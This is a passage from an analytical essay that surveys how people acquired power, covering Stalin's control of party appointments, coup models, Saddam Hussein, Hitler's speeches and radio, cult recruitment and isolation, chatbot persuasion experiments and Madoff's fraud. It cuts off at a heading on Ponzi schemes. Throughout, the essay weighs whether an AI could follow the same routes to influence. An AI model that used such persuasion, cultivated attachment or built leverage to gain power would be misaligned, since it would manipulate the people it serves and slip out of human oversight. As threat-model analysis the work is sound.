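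*The Origins of the Stalinist Bureaucracy* (Podsheldolkin, 1991) uses closed party archives to trace what the Secretariat did next. In June 1922 it gave its travelling instructors extensive rights over local party elections, and within the year they inspected more than two thirds of the regional organisations. Provincial committees had to send in three kinds of report, one of them secret. From August, a provincial secretary needed approval from above. A secretary who lost his post also lost high pay and a food ration. Regional secretaries earned 43 roubles a month when the average wage was under seven, and officials at their level received a monthly ration that included 4.6 kilos of meat or fish.

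Podsheldolkin estimates that only 97 of the 191 people who served as provincial secretaries between the summer of 1922 and the autumn of 1923 were elected, and that the centre appointed or "recommended" the other 94. One party leader complained at the time that about 30% were chosen this way, not knowing how widespread the practice was. Podsheldolkin presented his findings at a symposium on Trotsky, Stalin's chief rival, where the audience probably welcomed them. But even at 30%, the Secretariat was filling a large share of the most important provincial jobs.

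### How appointments became votes

The historian Robert Daniels called the result a "circular flow of power". It went round in four steps:

1. The Secretariat appoints a provincial secretary, and can later transfer him somewhere worse.
2. The secretary uses his control of the local party to pick its delegates to the congress.
3. The delegates elect the Central Committee and vote on disputes between the leaders.
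4. The Central Committee keeps the general secretary in his job and removes his rivals from theirs.

Congresses also enlarged the Central Committee from 27 full members in 1922 to 71 in 1927, which let provincial officials join without Stalin having to remove anyone.

Even so, Stalin never had a Politburo majority of his own during these years, so he needed allies, and he changed them over time.

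| Years | Stalin's main opponents | His main allies | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1923–25 | Leon Trotsky | Grigory Zinoviev, Lev Kamenev, Nikolai Bukharin | A party conference condemned Trotsky in January 1924, and he lost control of the army in January 1925 |
| 1925 | Zinoviev and Kamenev | Bukharin, Alexei Rykov, Mikhail Tomsky | Zinoviev and Kamenev lost a congress vote by 559 to 65 in December 1925 |
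| 1926–27 | Trotsky, Zinoviev and Kamenev | Bukharin, Rykov, Tomsky | The party expelled Trotsky and Zinoviev in November 1927 |
| 1928–29 | Bukharin, Rykov and Tomsky | Molotov and other long-standing supporters | Bukharin lost his Politburo seat in November 1929 |

The vote at the party congress of December 1925 is the best evidence that whoever controlled a local party controlled its delegates. Zinoviev ran the party in Leningrad, and the Leningrad delegation voted almost unanimously for him while nearly everybody else voted against him. He controlled delegates the same way Stalin did, but only in one city. Within weeks of the congress, the leadership sent a team to Leningrad to campaign against him in the factories, and Sergei Kirov, an ally of Stalin, took over the city's party.

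### Did the officials obey Stalin or agree with him?

In *Stalin as General Secretary*, Harris (2009) calls the sources of Stalin's power "much described and little studied". He says that archival evidence supports historians who doubt that Stalin could count on the provincial secretaries' personal loyalty, although Daniels's account makes them sound like Stalin's clients.

Harris gives the reasons in a later article (Harris 2017, *The Bolshevik Party Transformed*). The party grew from about 20,000 members in February 1917 to more than 500,000 by the mid-1920s. The Secretariat could hardly keep up, and according to one of its own documents it assigned staff "completely blindly". Harris found very little evidence that Stalin chose people for their loyalty to him. Many transfers were meant to end quarrels between local officials that had stopped whole committees from working. The usual remedy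 was to send some of the officials to another province.

Harris thinks the secretaries backed Stalin's side because they agreed with it. In the autumn of 1923, Trotsky called for elections to all party committees and an end to appointment from above. This might have worked in Moscow, but the provinces had few well-educated members and few experienced administrators, and secretaries there expected elections to cause more quarrels and threaten the first signs of economic recovery. Each further round of the dispute disrupted their work, and by 1927 few of them objected to Trotsky's expulsion.

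This correction is a good one, but it weakens the circular flow argument less than it seems to. Officials whom the centre had appointed had an obvious interest in opposing a man who wanted to abolish appointment, whether or not they had ever met Stalin, so the Secretariat may not have needed to select them for loyalty. For 1922 and 1923, the archives cast doubt on the stronger claim that Stalin planted a network of personal followers from the beginning.

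Nikolai Uglanov's career fits this reading. He took over the Moscow party in 1924 and helped to defeat Zinoviev the following year. In 1928 he sided with Bukharin, so gratitude to Stalin had not been enough to keep him loyal. But Stalin could still remove officials whose loyalty he had failed to secure by choosing them, and by the end of November 1928 Molotov had replaced Uglanov in Moscow.

Stephen Kotkin's biography *Stalin: Paradoxes of Power* (2014) puts more weight than Harris does on the office and on luck. In his telling, Stalin had the makings of a personal dictatorship almost as soon as Lenin fell ill, because the party's staffing, information and police business already went through the general secretary. Kotkin's question is therefore less how Stalin won power than why nobody took it away. One chance to do so came in May 1924, when the party's leaders discussed notes attributed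 to Lenin from December 1922 and January 1923. The notes warned that Stalin had gathered enormous power and proposed removing him. Kotkin doubts that Lenin dictated them, but the leaders believed that he had. Zinoviev and Kamenev argued for keeping Stalin because they feared Trotsky more.

### What Trotsky lacked

Trotsky is the obvious example to cite for the view that brilliance doesn't bring power. He had organised the seizure of power in 1917, built the Red Army and won a civil war with it, and he wrote and spoke better than any of his rivals. Stalin, by contrast, was obscure. Nikita Khrushchev, a later Soviet leader, told a party congress in 1956 that 99% of those present had known very little about Stalin before 1924. *Revolution and Politics in Russia* quotes the remark and observes that Stalin gained great power before he gained fame.

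Trotsky also held office, as head of the army, but he lacked the kind of resource that produced votes. He had joined the Bolsheviks only in 1917, after years of public quarrels with Lenin, and had no provincial organisation of his own. Oratory, which helped Hitler greatly, was less useful in a party where local secretaries chose the audience.

Trotsky also turned down opportunities. In September 1922 he refused Lenin's proposal to make him a deputy head of government. In March 1923 Lenin asked him to take up a case against Stalin over the harsh treatment of Georgian communists. Trotsky pleaded ill health, and he didn't attack Stalin at the congress the next month. He kept quiet when the leaders discussed Lenin's notes in 1924. He never tried to use the army against his colleagues, and later wrote that doing so would have led to a military dictatorship.

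Bad health accounts for some of this. Harris reports that Trotsky was ill for much of 1923 with the consequences of malaria and seldom came to the Politburo, whose members sometimes met at his flat to accommodate him. But he also handled his colleagues badly. In early December 1923 they thought they had agreed a compromise with him, but within days he was publishing articles attacking it. *Lenin's Succession*, from Seventeen Moments in Soviet History, recounts that in November 1924 he reminded the party that Zinoviev and Kamenev had opposed the 1917 uprising. This was true, but it gave the two men whose support he most needed another reason to stay with Stalin. By the time Zinoviev and Kamenev joined forces with Trotsky in 1926, Zinoviev had already lost control of Leningrad.

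Trotsky's intelligence did a lot to make him one of the most powerful men in Russia. But the seven or so people at the top were all capable, and other things decided how they ranked.

### Allies who act too late

Why Stalin's colleagues let him do it is a puzzle that applies to other dictators too. Svolik's *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes* starts from the fact that a dictator's allies are also the people most likely to overthrow him. By Svolik's count, insiders overthrew 205 of the 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008 in coups.

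His model has two players, a dictator and a ruling coalition whose support he needs. In each period the dictator chooses whether to respect the agreed division of power or to grab some of the coalition's share. The coalition sees only an imperfect sign of his choice, such as a reshuffle that might be routine, and then decides whether to attempt a coup. If the coup fails, the plotters are severely punished. If the coalition does nothing and the dictator was grabbing power, a later coup is less likely to succeed.

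As an invented example, suppose an ally's position is worth 10 to him. A successful coup preserves it, and a failed one leaves him with nothing. If he does nothing, he keeps 10 if the ruler's latest move was innocent and 7 if it was a power grab. If p is the chance that a coup succeeds and q is the chance that the move was a power grab, the coup is worth 10p and doing nothing is worth 10 − 3q. The ally should therefore attempt a coup only when q is greater than 10(1 − p)/3.

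| Chance that a coup succeeds | How sure the ally must be that the ruler is grabbing power |
|---|---|
| 85% | More than 50% |
| 75% | More than 83% |
| 65% | A coup is not worth it even if he is certain |

If each successful grab takes ten points off a coup's chances, the allies have two opportunities to stop the ruler, and at both they may reasonably be unsure what he is doing. By the time they are certain, they can no longer stop him. Svolik calls a dictatorship "contested" while a coup remains a credible threat, and "established" once it doesn't. Most dictators never become established, because their allies remove them or the threat of a coup keeps them in check. Boix and Svolik (2009) argue in *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government* that power-sharing itself depends on this threat, so parties and legislatures can help a dictator and his allies share power only while the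 allies could credibly rebel.

Members of a real coalition must also guess whether the others will join in, and talking about it is dangerous. On 11 July 1928 Bukharin secretly visited Kamenev, whom he had helped to defeat three years earlier, compared Stalin to Genghis Khan and hinted at an alliance. No alliance followed, but Kamenev's notes leaked, supporters of Trotsky published them early in 1929, and Stalin used them as proof that Bukharin was plotting.

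Lavrenty Beria's colleagues did stop him in time. Beria had run Stalin's secret police ruthlessly and then managed the Soviet atomic bomb project with great success. When Stalin died on 5 March 1953, Beria took charge of a merged ministry of police and state security. The other leaders all knew what he could do with it, whereas Stalin had looked like a useful clerk in 1922. Khrushchev sounded them out one at a time, won over Beria's closest ally, Georgy Malenkov, and got help from the army, the one armed force Beria didn't control. Officers led by Marshal Georgy Zhukov arrested Beria at a leadership meeting on 26 June, and he was dead before the end of the year.

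Khrushchev led the party's Secretariat. In June 1957 a majority of the top leadership voted to remove him, and he appealed to the Central Committee, where many of the provincial secretaries owed him their promotion. They kept him and threw out his opponents. The circular flow that had helped Stalin also helped Khrushchev, whose temperament was very different.

### Why rulers avoid brilliant deputies

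A ruler who has beaten his rivals still has to hire people, and some of them may be clever enough to replace him. *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011), by Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, models this trade-off between loyalty and competence. Gehlbach, in *Dictators and Their Viziers, Absent and Present*, credits it as the first model of the trade-off in autocracies.

The players are a dictator, a deputy (the vizier) and an outside enemy who may be strong or weak. The dictator chooses how competent a deputy to hire. The enemy then offers the deputy a reward for changing sides, and the deputy accepts or refuses. A more competent deputy is better at judging whether the enemy is strong enough to win.

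Suppose that a dictator's enemies are equally likely to be strong or weak, and that a strong enemy wins if the deputy helps him, while a weak one loses even with his help. Suppose also that loyalty is worth 6 to the deputy, joining a successful plot is worth 10, and joining a failed one is worth nothing because the dictator has him shot. An incompetent deputy can't tell strong enemies from weak ones, so treason is worth 5 to him on average, less than loyalty, and he stays loyal. A competent deputy can tell them apart, so he refuses the weak enemies and joins the strong ones. This makes him more dangerous to the dictator, even if he is no more treacherous by nature.

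The dictator could try to outbid the enemy, but he can pay a promised reward only if he survives, so his promise is worth least when he is in the most danger. Egorov and Sonin conclude that dictators, especially weak ones, will sacrifice competence for loyalty.

Gehlbach describes newer work with Zhaotian Luo and Spencer Pantoja in which the deputy himself threatens the ruler. An incompetent ruler may do best with no regular deputy. Idi Amin of Uganda, for example, often served as his own defence minister. Most rulers pick a deputy who is neither too weak nor too able, such as Molotov, whom Trotsky called "mediocrity personified". Only a very competent ruler, such as Kemal Atatürk in Turkey, can comfortably employ a very competent deputy.

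Visible brilliance can therefore be a handicap for an ambitious person inside such a regime, and looking harmless can help. According to Gregory's *Lenin's Brain*, it helped Stalin that other leaders underestimated him as a dull bureaucrat. The models apply less well to jobs with a technical result that the ruler badly wants, such as the atomic bomb project, which Stalin gave to Beria.

### Saddam Hussein

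In Iraq, a ruler chose an able deputy and lost his position to him. The Ba'ath Party, an Arab nationalist movement, took power in a coup in July 1968 under General Ahmed Hassan al-Bakr. Saddam Hussein, a relative of Bakr's who was then 31, ran the party's security organisation, and by the end of 1969 he was deputy chairman of the country's governing council. Saddam had never been an officer and lacked the military rank and the army's respect that Bakr had.

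Over the next decade Saddam put relatives and men from his home region into the security services, and used party members in the army to watch the officers. Bakr presumably thought a kinsman with no military following was no threat. On 16 July 1979 Bakr resigned, officially because of his health, and Saddam became president. Six days later Saddam called a meeting of senior party members and had it filmed. A colleague who had objected to the handover and had been in custody since then read out a confession to a plot. As an official called out names, guards led 68 people from the hall. A special court condemned 22 of them to death, and other party members had to serve in the firing squads.

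Saddam used violence earlier and more openly than Stalin, but the order of events was similar. He first gained control of appointments in the security services under someone else's authority, and turned on his equals only when they had no armed men left to call on. He also made colleagues carry out the executions, so they shared the guilt and a later coalition against him was harder to form.

### How often it happens

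Most dictators don't gain as much personal power as Stalin or Saddam did. *How Dictatorships Work*, by Geddes, Wright and Frantz, uses data on about 200 dictatorial regimes since the Second World War to examine how some rulers take power from the rest of the elite. It measures this by visible signs, most of them about personnel, such as whether the leader personally controls senior appointments, military promotions and the security services.

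Democracy Digest's *The new dictators*, summarising an article by Andrea Kendall-Taylor and two co-authors, reports that regimes with power highly concentrated in one person rose from 23% of dictatorships in 1988 to 40% in 2016. Part of this rise probably reflects the collapse of communist one-party states around 1990, which removed many collectively run dictatorships from the total. The figures also don't show how many leaders tried to concentrate power and failed, so they don't give a success rate.

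### What Stalin's abilities needed

No one gave Stalin an intelligence test, but Kotkin rejects Trotsky's view of him as a mediocrity and describes a good student, a constant reader and a formidable organiser. The abilities that seem to have mattered most for Stalin in the 1920s were less glamorous than Trotsky's, and each depended on something the party already had.

Stalin had an excellent memory for people and took trouble over provincial officials whom grander colleagues ignored. This was useful because the Secretariat kept files on those officials and could move them. He also did an enormous amount of dull work. In 1923 his colleagues worried about his control of staffing, and gave Zinoviev, Trotsky and Bukharin seats on the Organisation Bureau, the committee that dealt with it. Zinoviev later said that he had attended once or twice and that the other two had apparently never come. They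 had the same formal access to staffing decisions as Stalin, at least on that committee, but hardly used it.

Patience also helped Stalin. He let Zinoviev lead the attack on Trotsky, and he offered several times to resign, which made him look modest and obliged others to ask him to stay. His post had no fixed term, so he could wait longer than a politician who faces voters every four years.

Stalin's deceptions are hard to distinguish from real changes of mind. He defended Bukharin's mild policy towards the peasants while he needed Bukharin, then took grain by force in 1928 and pushed industrialisation harder than the opponents he had just expelled. In either case, a 1921 party ban on organised factions protected him. Rivals who gathered supporters before a congress were breaking discipline, but his Secretariat could present much the same activity as administration.

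The rivals Stalin beat were ruthless too. Trotsky had ordered executions in the civil war, and all of them had supported the secret police. Until 1929 Stalin mostly dismissed, expelled or exiled rival leaders, while the police broke up their meetings and arrested their supporters. The mass killing of party members came later, when he already controlled the police and faced no organised opposition. The police eventually arrested 1,108 of the 1,966 delegates to the 1934 party congress. Most of these people had made their careers under his Secretariat, and he evidently didn't trust them to stay loyal.

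## Demagogues, cult leaders and the limits of persuasion

Stalin rarely had to persuade the Soviet public, because the people who could dismiss him were officials and his Secretariat controlled their careers. Other leaders started without that control and seem to have talked their way to power. Adolf Hitler went from speaking in Munich beer halls to ruling Germany. Jim Jones, an American preacher, led more than 900 people to their deaths. If skill with words gave these men their power, an AI with the same skill might need few other resources.

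Persuasion can change what people believe, and it can get people who already agree to vote, give money or march. Neither guarantees that followers will stay once following the leader becomes expensive or dangerous. Leaders who keep their followers even then usually isolate them from outsiders and draw them into commitments that are hard to undo.

### Hitler's speeches

Oratory helped Hitler take over the Nazi Party, which was a different task from winning over a country of 65 million people. He joined in 1919, when it was a tiny Munich group, and soon became the speaker people paid to hear. When he resigned in July 1921, his colleagues gave him almost dictatorial control of the party to get him back.

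Bavaria lifted its ban on Hitler's public speaking in March 1927. Over the next six years he made 455 public appearances, with a combined attendance of at least 4.5 million. *Examining a Most Likely Case for Strong Campaign Effects* (Selb and Munzert, 2018) tested whether these appearances won votes. Hitler favoured populous areas and, once he started flying to rallies in 1932, areas near an airfield, so simply comparing places he visited with places he didn't would mislead. Selb and Munzert instead matched each county he visited with one that he had been about equally likely to visit but did not. They left out neighbouring areas because news of the speech could have spread there.

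They then compared how much the Nazi vote share had changed since the previous election in the two counties of each pair. Suppose it rose from 15% to 33% in a county that Hitler visited, and from 13% to 31% in its match. The visited county has a higher Nazi share, but the share rose 18 points in both, so the visit made no measurable difference.

That is roughly what Selb and Munzert found. Most of their estimates of the effect of Hitler's speeches were within one percentage point of zero, as a share of eligible voters, and chance could explain nearly all of them. Between 1930 and July 1932, when the Nazi party made its greatest gains, it did slightly worse where he had spoken.

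The one clear exception was the second round of the presidential election in April 1932. The incumbent, Paul von Hindenburg, was 84 and did not campaign himself, and his emergency decree had cut the campaign to six days. Hitler chartered a plane and made 21 appearances around the country. IFLScience's *Hitler's inflammatory campaign speeches weren't the deciding factor in Nazi Party rise* reports that these rallies gained him one or two percentage points in the areas where he held them. Hitler still lost, by 53% to 37%.

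This method can't detect anything that raised the Nazi vote everywhere at once, such as a national reputation as a speaker. Selb and Munzert think such an effect was limited, because the Nazis had little access to radio, their national newspaper sold few copies and most of the press was local. They accept that Hitler's speeches may have helped in other ways, such as by raising money. But between elections, local party organisation grew no faster in the areas he had visited than elsewhere.

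### How he rose anyway

The Nazis won 2.6% of the vote in 1928, 18.3% in 1930 and 37.3% in July 1932. Hitler had been making much the same speeches for years, but the economy had collapsed. After the 1929 stock market crash, American lenders recalled their short-term loans to Germany, and by early 1932 about six million Germans were out of work. Many voters had given up on the established parties. The centrist parties lost their majority in 1930, and from then on governments relied on presidential decrees.

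The Nazis also had an organisation that could reach these voters. By January 1933 the party had roughly 850,000 members, local branches, trained speakers and a paramilitary force that beat up opponents. A farmer who had never heard Hitler could still go to a Nazi meeting in the next village. Party workers mobilised people who never heard him, which may be why his visits made so little difference.

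Even so, Hitler became chancellor through a deal rather than through votes. Hindenburg refused to appoint him after the July election, and in November the Nazi share of the vote fell to 33.1%. Hitler took office on 30 January 1933 because Hindenburg and the former chancellor Franz von Papen agreed to terms that they expected to keep him in check. Only three members of the new cabinet, including Hitler, were Nazis, but the post gave his party access to the police and the radio. After a fire at the parliament building in February, the government suspended most civil liberties and arrested Communist leaders. In the March 1933 election, the Nazis still won only 43.9% of the vote.

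So persuasion, his own and his party's, made Hitler the leader of the largest party in a country already in crisis. Without that position, nobody would have offered him anything in the bargaining. The bargain gave him a government, which he used to remove everyone who could have taken it back.

### Control of the radio

German radio gives a clearer measure of what propaganda can do, because control of it changed hands while the audience stayed much the same. *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) compares districts with strong and weak radio signals. Programmes avoided politics until 1929, then favoured the government and almost entirely excluded the Nazis until Hitler became chancellor. Hitler, who had never had access to radio before, then kept nearly all other parties off the air and spoke on it 16 times in the five weeks before the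 March 1933 election.

| Election | Slant of the radio | Nazi vote | Estimated Nazi vote without radio |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1930 | Pro-government | 18.2% | 22.3% |
| March 1933 | Pro-Nazi | 43.9% | 41.0% |

Adena and colleagues also estimated persuasion rates, the share of the audience that changed its behaviour because of a message. If each radio subscription reached four voters, the rate was about 37% for the government's message in 1930 and 10% for the Nazi message in 1933. The Nazi campaign was shorter and aimed mainly at poor workers, who seldom owned a radio. It is also easier to talk people out of voting for a party than into voting for it, since they can stay at home.

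After the Nazis had consolidated power, radio broadcasts increased denunciations of Jews and antisemitic letters to a Nazi newspaper in places with a long history of antisemitism, but reduced them in places without one. People who already hated Jews became more willing to act on it, while others seem to have thought worse of the regime. So a propagandist who can reach everybody may still lose support in some places by saying the same thing everywhere.

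In the mid-1930s about 30 million Americans listened every week to radio broadcasts by Charles Coughlin, a Catholic priest near Detroit who had no government behind him. He had supported President Franklin Roosevelt, but by 1936 he was calling Roosevelt a liar controlled by bankers and communists.

Wang (2021), in *Media, Pulpit, and Populist Persuasion*, measured the effect on that year's election. Coughlin's stations were mostly in big cities, where people voted differently anyway, so Wang used differences in reception caused by hills, which weaken a signal regardless of a county's politics. He compared counties that would have received equally strong signals over flat ground but did not because of the terrain.

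Roosevelt's share of the vote was a little over two percentage points lower for each additional standard deviation of exposure to Coughlin, and the drop was larger in heavily Catholic counties. Exposure to stations that didn't carry Coughlin had no such effect. Two points is a lot for one broadcaster, but Roosevelt won 46 of the 48 states. By Wang's estimates, if exposure had been one standard deviation higher everywhere, he would have lost only one more state, New Hampshire.

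Coughlin was much worse at getting votes for his own side. He helped found the Union Party and promised to stop broadcasting if its candidate, William Lemke, did not get nine million votes. Lemke got fewer than 900,000. Most of the voters Coughlin turned against Roosevelt apparently went to the Republicans, who already had a national organisation and a realistic chance of governing.

He also depended on radio stations he did not own and on the Church. In 1939 the broadcasters' association adopted a code that kept controversial speakers from buying airtime, and by 1940 he was off the air. The government barred his newspaper from the post in 1942, and his superiors told him to choose between politics and the priesthood. PBS's *The Father Coughlin Story* (2022) quotes his explanation for not resisting. He believed "the people would have supported me", but said he "didn't have the heart left,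 for my church had spoken". He never asked his supporters to take any risk for him, so nobody can know whether he was right.

### How a cult recruits and keeps members

Cult leaders reach far fewer people than demagogues do, but ask far more of them. The best evidence on how they get people to comply comes from the Unification Church, whose members, often called Moonies, believed that its Korean founder, Sun Myung Moon, was the Messiah. The process had four stages, which overlapped in practice.

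Recruitment began with an invitation to dinner or a weekend workshop. According to The Spectator (1984), members never left guests alone and flattered them lavishly. They told the sociologist Eileen Barker, who was there to study them, that she had a beautiful nose.

Commitment grew by small steps. The New York Review of Books describes how Chris Edwards, a graduate, went to a dinner with the group in California. In his fourth week he promised the group his complete devotion and took pride in indoctrinating newcomers. Recruiting others probably strengthened his commitment, because if he changed his mind he would have had to admit to misleading them. About six weeks after the dinner he was a full-time member.

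Isolation kept Edwards from the people who might have talked him out of it. He could write home only on cards decorated with clowns and puppies, and another member listened in when he phoned. Over time, members also lose the jobs, savings and friends that would make leaving easy.

The group extracted labour and money from members last, once they had few alternatives. British members worked long hours selling flowers and handing out tracts in the street, and they agreed to marry strangers Moon chose for them. Each sacrifice gave members another reason to believe the cause was worth it.

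Many people at the time called this brainwashing and assumed it was almost irresistible. Barker tested the idea by following more than 1,000 people who attended residential workshops in the London area in 1979. *Stepping out of the ivory tower* (2011) reports that 90% did not join, and that most of those who did left voluntarily within two years. By then, about 4% of those who attended were still full-time members. When Barker said on the radio that Britain had fewer than 150 Moonies, many indignant listeners contacted the station because they had seen so many of them in the street.

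Everyone who attended had already agreed to spend a weekend or more with the group, so the success rate among the general public would have been far lower than 4%. Critics of Barker's conclusion reply that 4% is remarkable for such a short event. Only about 1% of the people at Billy Graham's Christian rallies came forward to declare their faith, and they then went home to their jobs and families. The workshops were a weak form of mind control, but they were fairly effective at finding the few people who would give up everything.

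Former members' accounts tend to make the techniques sound stronger than they were. Barker's earlier review, *Religious Movements* (1986), notes that people who left on their own initiative condemned their groups much less than people who had gone through "deprogramming", in which families paid someone to kidnap a member and hold them until they renounced the group. Many of the studies supporting the brainwashing theory relied on people who had been deprogrammed.

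### Three movements with committed followers

A few groups got their followers to kill or die. Their leaders had what sociologists call charismatic authority, which rests on followers' belief in a leader's extraordinary personal gifts, but these leaders controlled very different resources.

| Movement | Followers | Resources | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's Temple, United States and Guyana | A few thousand at its peak, about 1,000 of them in Guyana | Members' wages, homes and pensions | More than 900 died in November 1978 |
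| Aum Shinrikyo, Japan | About 10,000 in Japan, over 1,000 of them in communes | Donations, businesses and a chemical plant | Police arrested the leader in 1995, and Japan executed him in 2018 |
| Taiping, China | Perhaps 20,000 in early 1851, hundreds of thousands by 1853 | Pooled property, armies and taxes from conquered land | Government forces took its capital in July 1864 |

Jim Jones, the leader of the Peoples Temple, first used his followers for ordinary politics. In 1975 they canvassed for George Moscone, who narrowly won the election for mayor of San Francisco and later gave Jones a seat on the city's housing commission. A few hundred people who will turn up anywhere on request are very useful in a close local election. But in 1977 journalists published former members' accounts of beatings and fraud, and Jones moved with most of his remaining followers to Jonestown, a settlement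 in the Guyanese jungle where he controlled the food, the passports and the news.

When a visiting congressman, Leo Ryan, tried to leave with some defectors in November 1978, Jones's gunmen killed him and four others. Jones then ordered everyone to take cyanide, which they had rehearsed several times. But Barker doubts that everyone was willing, since adults poisoned the babies first and several people died of gunshot wounds as they tried to escape. Nearly 300 of the dead were under 17. Jonestown is poor evidence of what words alone can do, because Jones also had armed guards and his followers had nowhere to go.

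Shoko Asahara, the leader of Aum Shinrikyo, had devoted followers but little popular support. In November 1989 his followers murdered a lawyer who was campaigning against the group, along with the lawyer's wife and baby son. Three months later Asahara and 24 other members ran for parliament. He got 1,783 votes, and none of the 25 candidates won a seat. The group turned to weapons instead. It had recruited science graduates, who made the nerve gas sarin, and in March 1995 members released it on the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people. The police then raided the group's buildings and arrested its leaders. The small, devoted group was able to commit mass murder but had no means of governing outsiders.

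The Taiping movement came to govern millions. Its founder, Hong Xiuquan, was a village teacher from southern China who failed the civil service examination four times. After the third failure he fell ill and had visions. He later read a Christian tract and concluded that he was the younger brother of Jesus.

Hong's friend Feng Yunshan did much of the early organising, in the poor hill country of Guangxi province. Many converts were Hakka, a minority who were fighting their neighbours over land. Bandits were also a threat, and the weakened government failed to control them. The movement offered protection as well as salvation. Members put their property into a common treasury, and once government troops attacked, deserting was hardly safer than fighting. They rebelled openly in January 1851, and in March 1853 they captured Nanjing, one of the largest cities in the empire, which Hong made his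 capital.

The movement's religious authority then became a weakness. Yang Xiuqing, a former charcoal burner who had become its most capable commander, went into trances and spoke as God the Father, which allowed him to rebuke Hong. In 1856 Hong's allies killed Yang and thousands of his followers. The rebels also attacked Confucianism, which drove educated landowners to raise armies for the government. Britain and France eventually helped the government too. Hong died in June 1864, weeks before Nanjing fell. The war had killed at least 20 million people.

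Hong failed the exam that China used to select its officials, but he later took control of much of the country. His visions gave the Taiping movement its purpose, but in a more peaceful province a prophet like him would have attracted a congregation at most. The movement could expand because it had an army, which it was able to raise because thousands of people already needed one.

### What chatbots can do

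Experiments with chatbots can measure changes in belief much more precisely than historical evidence can. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports experiments in which nearly 77,000 British adults discussed political issues with 19 language models. Participants then rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared these ratings with those of people who had not had a persuasive conversation. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions shifted ratings by about 16 points on average, and by 26 points among people who had initially disagreed.

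| What the researchers changed | Effect on persuasion |
|---|---|
| Training the model specifically to persuade | Up to 51% more |
| Giving it a better strategy, above all using many facts | Up to 27% more |
| A conversation instead of a short written message | 41% to 52% more |
| Ten times more computing power in training the model | About 1.6 points more |
| Tailoring arguments to the individual | Less than 1 point more |

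The models in this study persuaded people mainly by producing a lot of relevant information quickly. In the most persuasive set-up, about 30% of the checkable claims were inaccurate. Personal information hardly mattered, although the popular fear is of a machine that persuades each person by studying their psychology.

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Hause Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports similar experiments before real elections. Two months before the 2024 American election, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale, several times the effect of typical campaign advertisements in earlier studies. A chatbot arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, where voters had probably heard less about the candidates, the shifts were around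 10 points. In these experiments too, the chatbots relied on facts and evidence, and became much less persuasive when the researchers stopped them from using any.

These numbers are not directly comparable with those for Hitler or Coughlin, which are shares of the vote. Someone who moves from 20 to 30 on a scale of support for a candidate will probably still vote for the opponent. The effects also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again a month after a conversation with GPT-4o, roughly 40% of the effect remained, so a shift of 10 points would have shrunk to about 4. Participants were also paid, whereas few voters would choose to spend ten minutes with a chatbot promoting the other side. If they did, both sides could use chatbots, and the effects could largely cancel out, as those of rival campaigns do in most elections. But the models in both studies date from 2025 or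 earlier, and today's may well be more persuasive.

### From opinions to a following

People who join a movement give up things they can't easily recover, and they do it in front of others who will notice if they leave. Unification Church members lived and worked together, so a member with doubts faced losing a home and every current friend at once. A ten-minute conversation creates no such commitment, however good the arguments are. Someone who changes a survey answer afterward can do it in private, give up nothing, and change it back the next day.

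Some people form lasting attachments to chatbots. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. With some 800 million weekly users, that came to about 1.2 million people. The Unification Church needed members to sit with every guest, so a success rate of 4% kept it small, but a chatbot can talk to millions of people at the same time. If one user in 10,000 became as devoted to a chatbot as Asahara's followers were to him, 100 million users would include 10,000 such devotees, as many as Aum Shinrikyo had in Japan.

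Attachment to a chatbot is not yet devotion of that kind, although at least one case is alarming. On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail, aged 19, broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had exchanged thousands of messages with a companion chatbot he regarded as his girlfriend, and it had encouraged him when he described his plan. But he was seriously mentally ill and had been trying to get close to the royal family before he downloaded the app, so the chatbot seems to have strengthened an intention he already had.

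The largest collective action so far by users attached to a chatbot has been a customer protest. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a newer model in August 2025, many users said they had lost a friend, and some threatened to cancel their subscriptions. Within days the company restored GPT-4o for paying customers. The users had found each other online and organised themselves. There was no sign that the model had directed them, and they risked no more than a subscription. In February 2026 OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT again, despite more protests and petitions. By then, according to the company, only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

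## Fraud and organised crime as routes to wealth and power

Jim Jones got his followers' wages and homes only after drawing them into a closed community. Bernard Madoff, a New York financier, took far more from people who went on living ordinary lives, many of whom had never met him. In December 2008 his clients' statements showed balances of about $65 billion, almost none of which existed. Clients who had withdrawn less than they paid in lost nearly $20 billion of their own money.

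### How Madoff turned trust into money

Madoff started with a real reputation because he ran a successful stockbroking firm and had chaired the Nasdaq stock market. The investment business he ran alongside the firm was a Ponzi scheme, a fraud in which the operator pays earlier investors with later investors' deposits and calls the payments profit.

Madoff seemed reluctant to take new clients, which made an account feel like a privilege. Clients who asked too many questions risked losing theirs. He reported returns of roughly 10 to 12% a year, which were too modest to look like a swindle but suspiciously steady. One large fund that invested with him lost money in only seven of 174 months. New money came mostly through referrals. Clients told friends at their country clubs and charities, and other funds collected fees for passing on their own customers' savings. Satisfied clients reassured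 new ones, though none of them had seen anything except Madoff's statements and the cheques he paid.

Some outsiders did see through him. JURIST's *SEC inspector general report details Madoff investigation errors* (2009) describes six complaints that reached the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator, between 1992 and 2008. One came in 2005 from Harry Markopolos, a fraud investigator, who pointed out that Madoff's supposed strategy would have needed more stock options than existed in the whole market. A basic check of his trades would have exposed him. According to ABA Journal's *SEC Never Did 'Thorough & Competent' Madoff Probe, Internal Report Says*, Madoff's firm made none of the trades it claimed during perhaps 13 of the fraud's 20 or so years. In 2006 SEC staff asked for his account number at the clearing house that records who owns which shares. Madoff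 expected them to catch him within days, but they never made the check.

According to beSpacific's *Executive Summary, Investigation of Failure of the SEC to Uncover Bernard Madoff's*, the SEC's inspector general found no sign that Madoff had corrupted anyone at the agency. His standing in the industry probably made his weak answers sound convincing. Markopolos understood the mathematics better than the regulators did, but unlike them, he had no authority to demand Madoff's records.

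### Why a Ponzi scheme runs out

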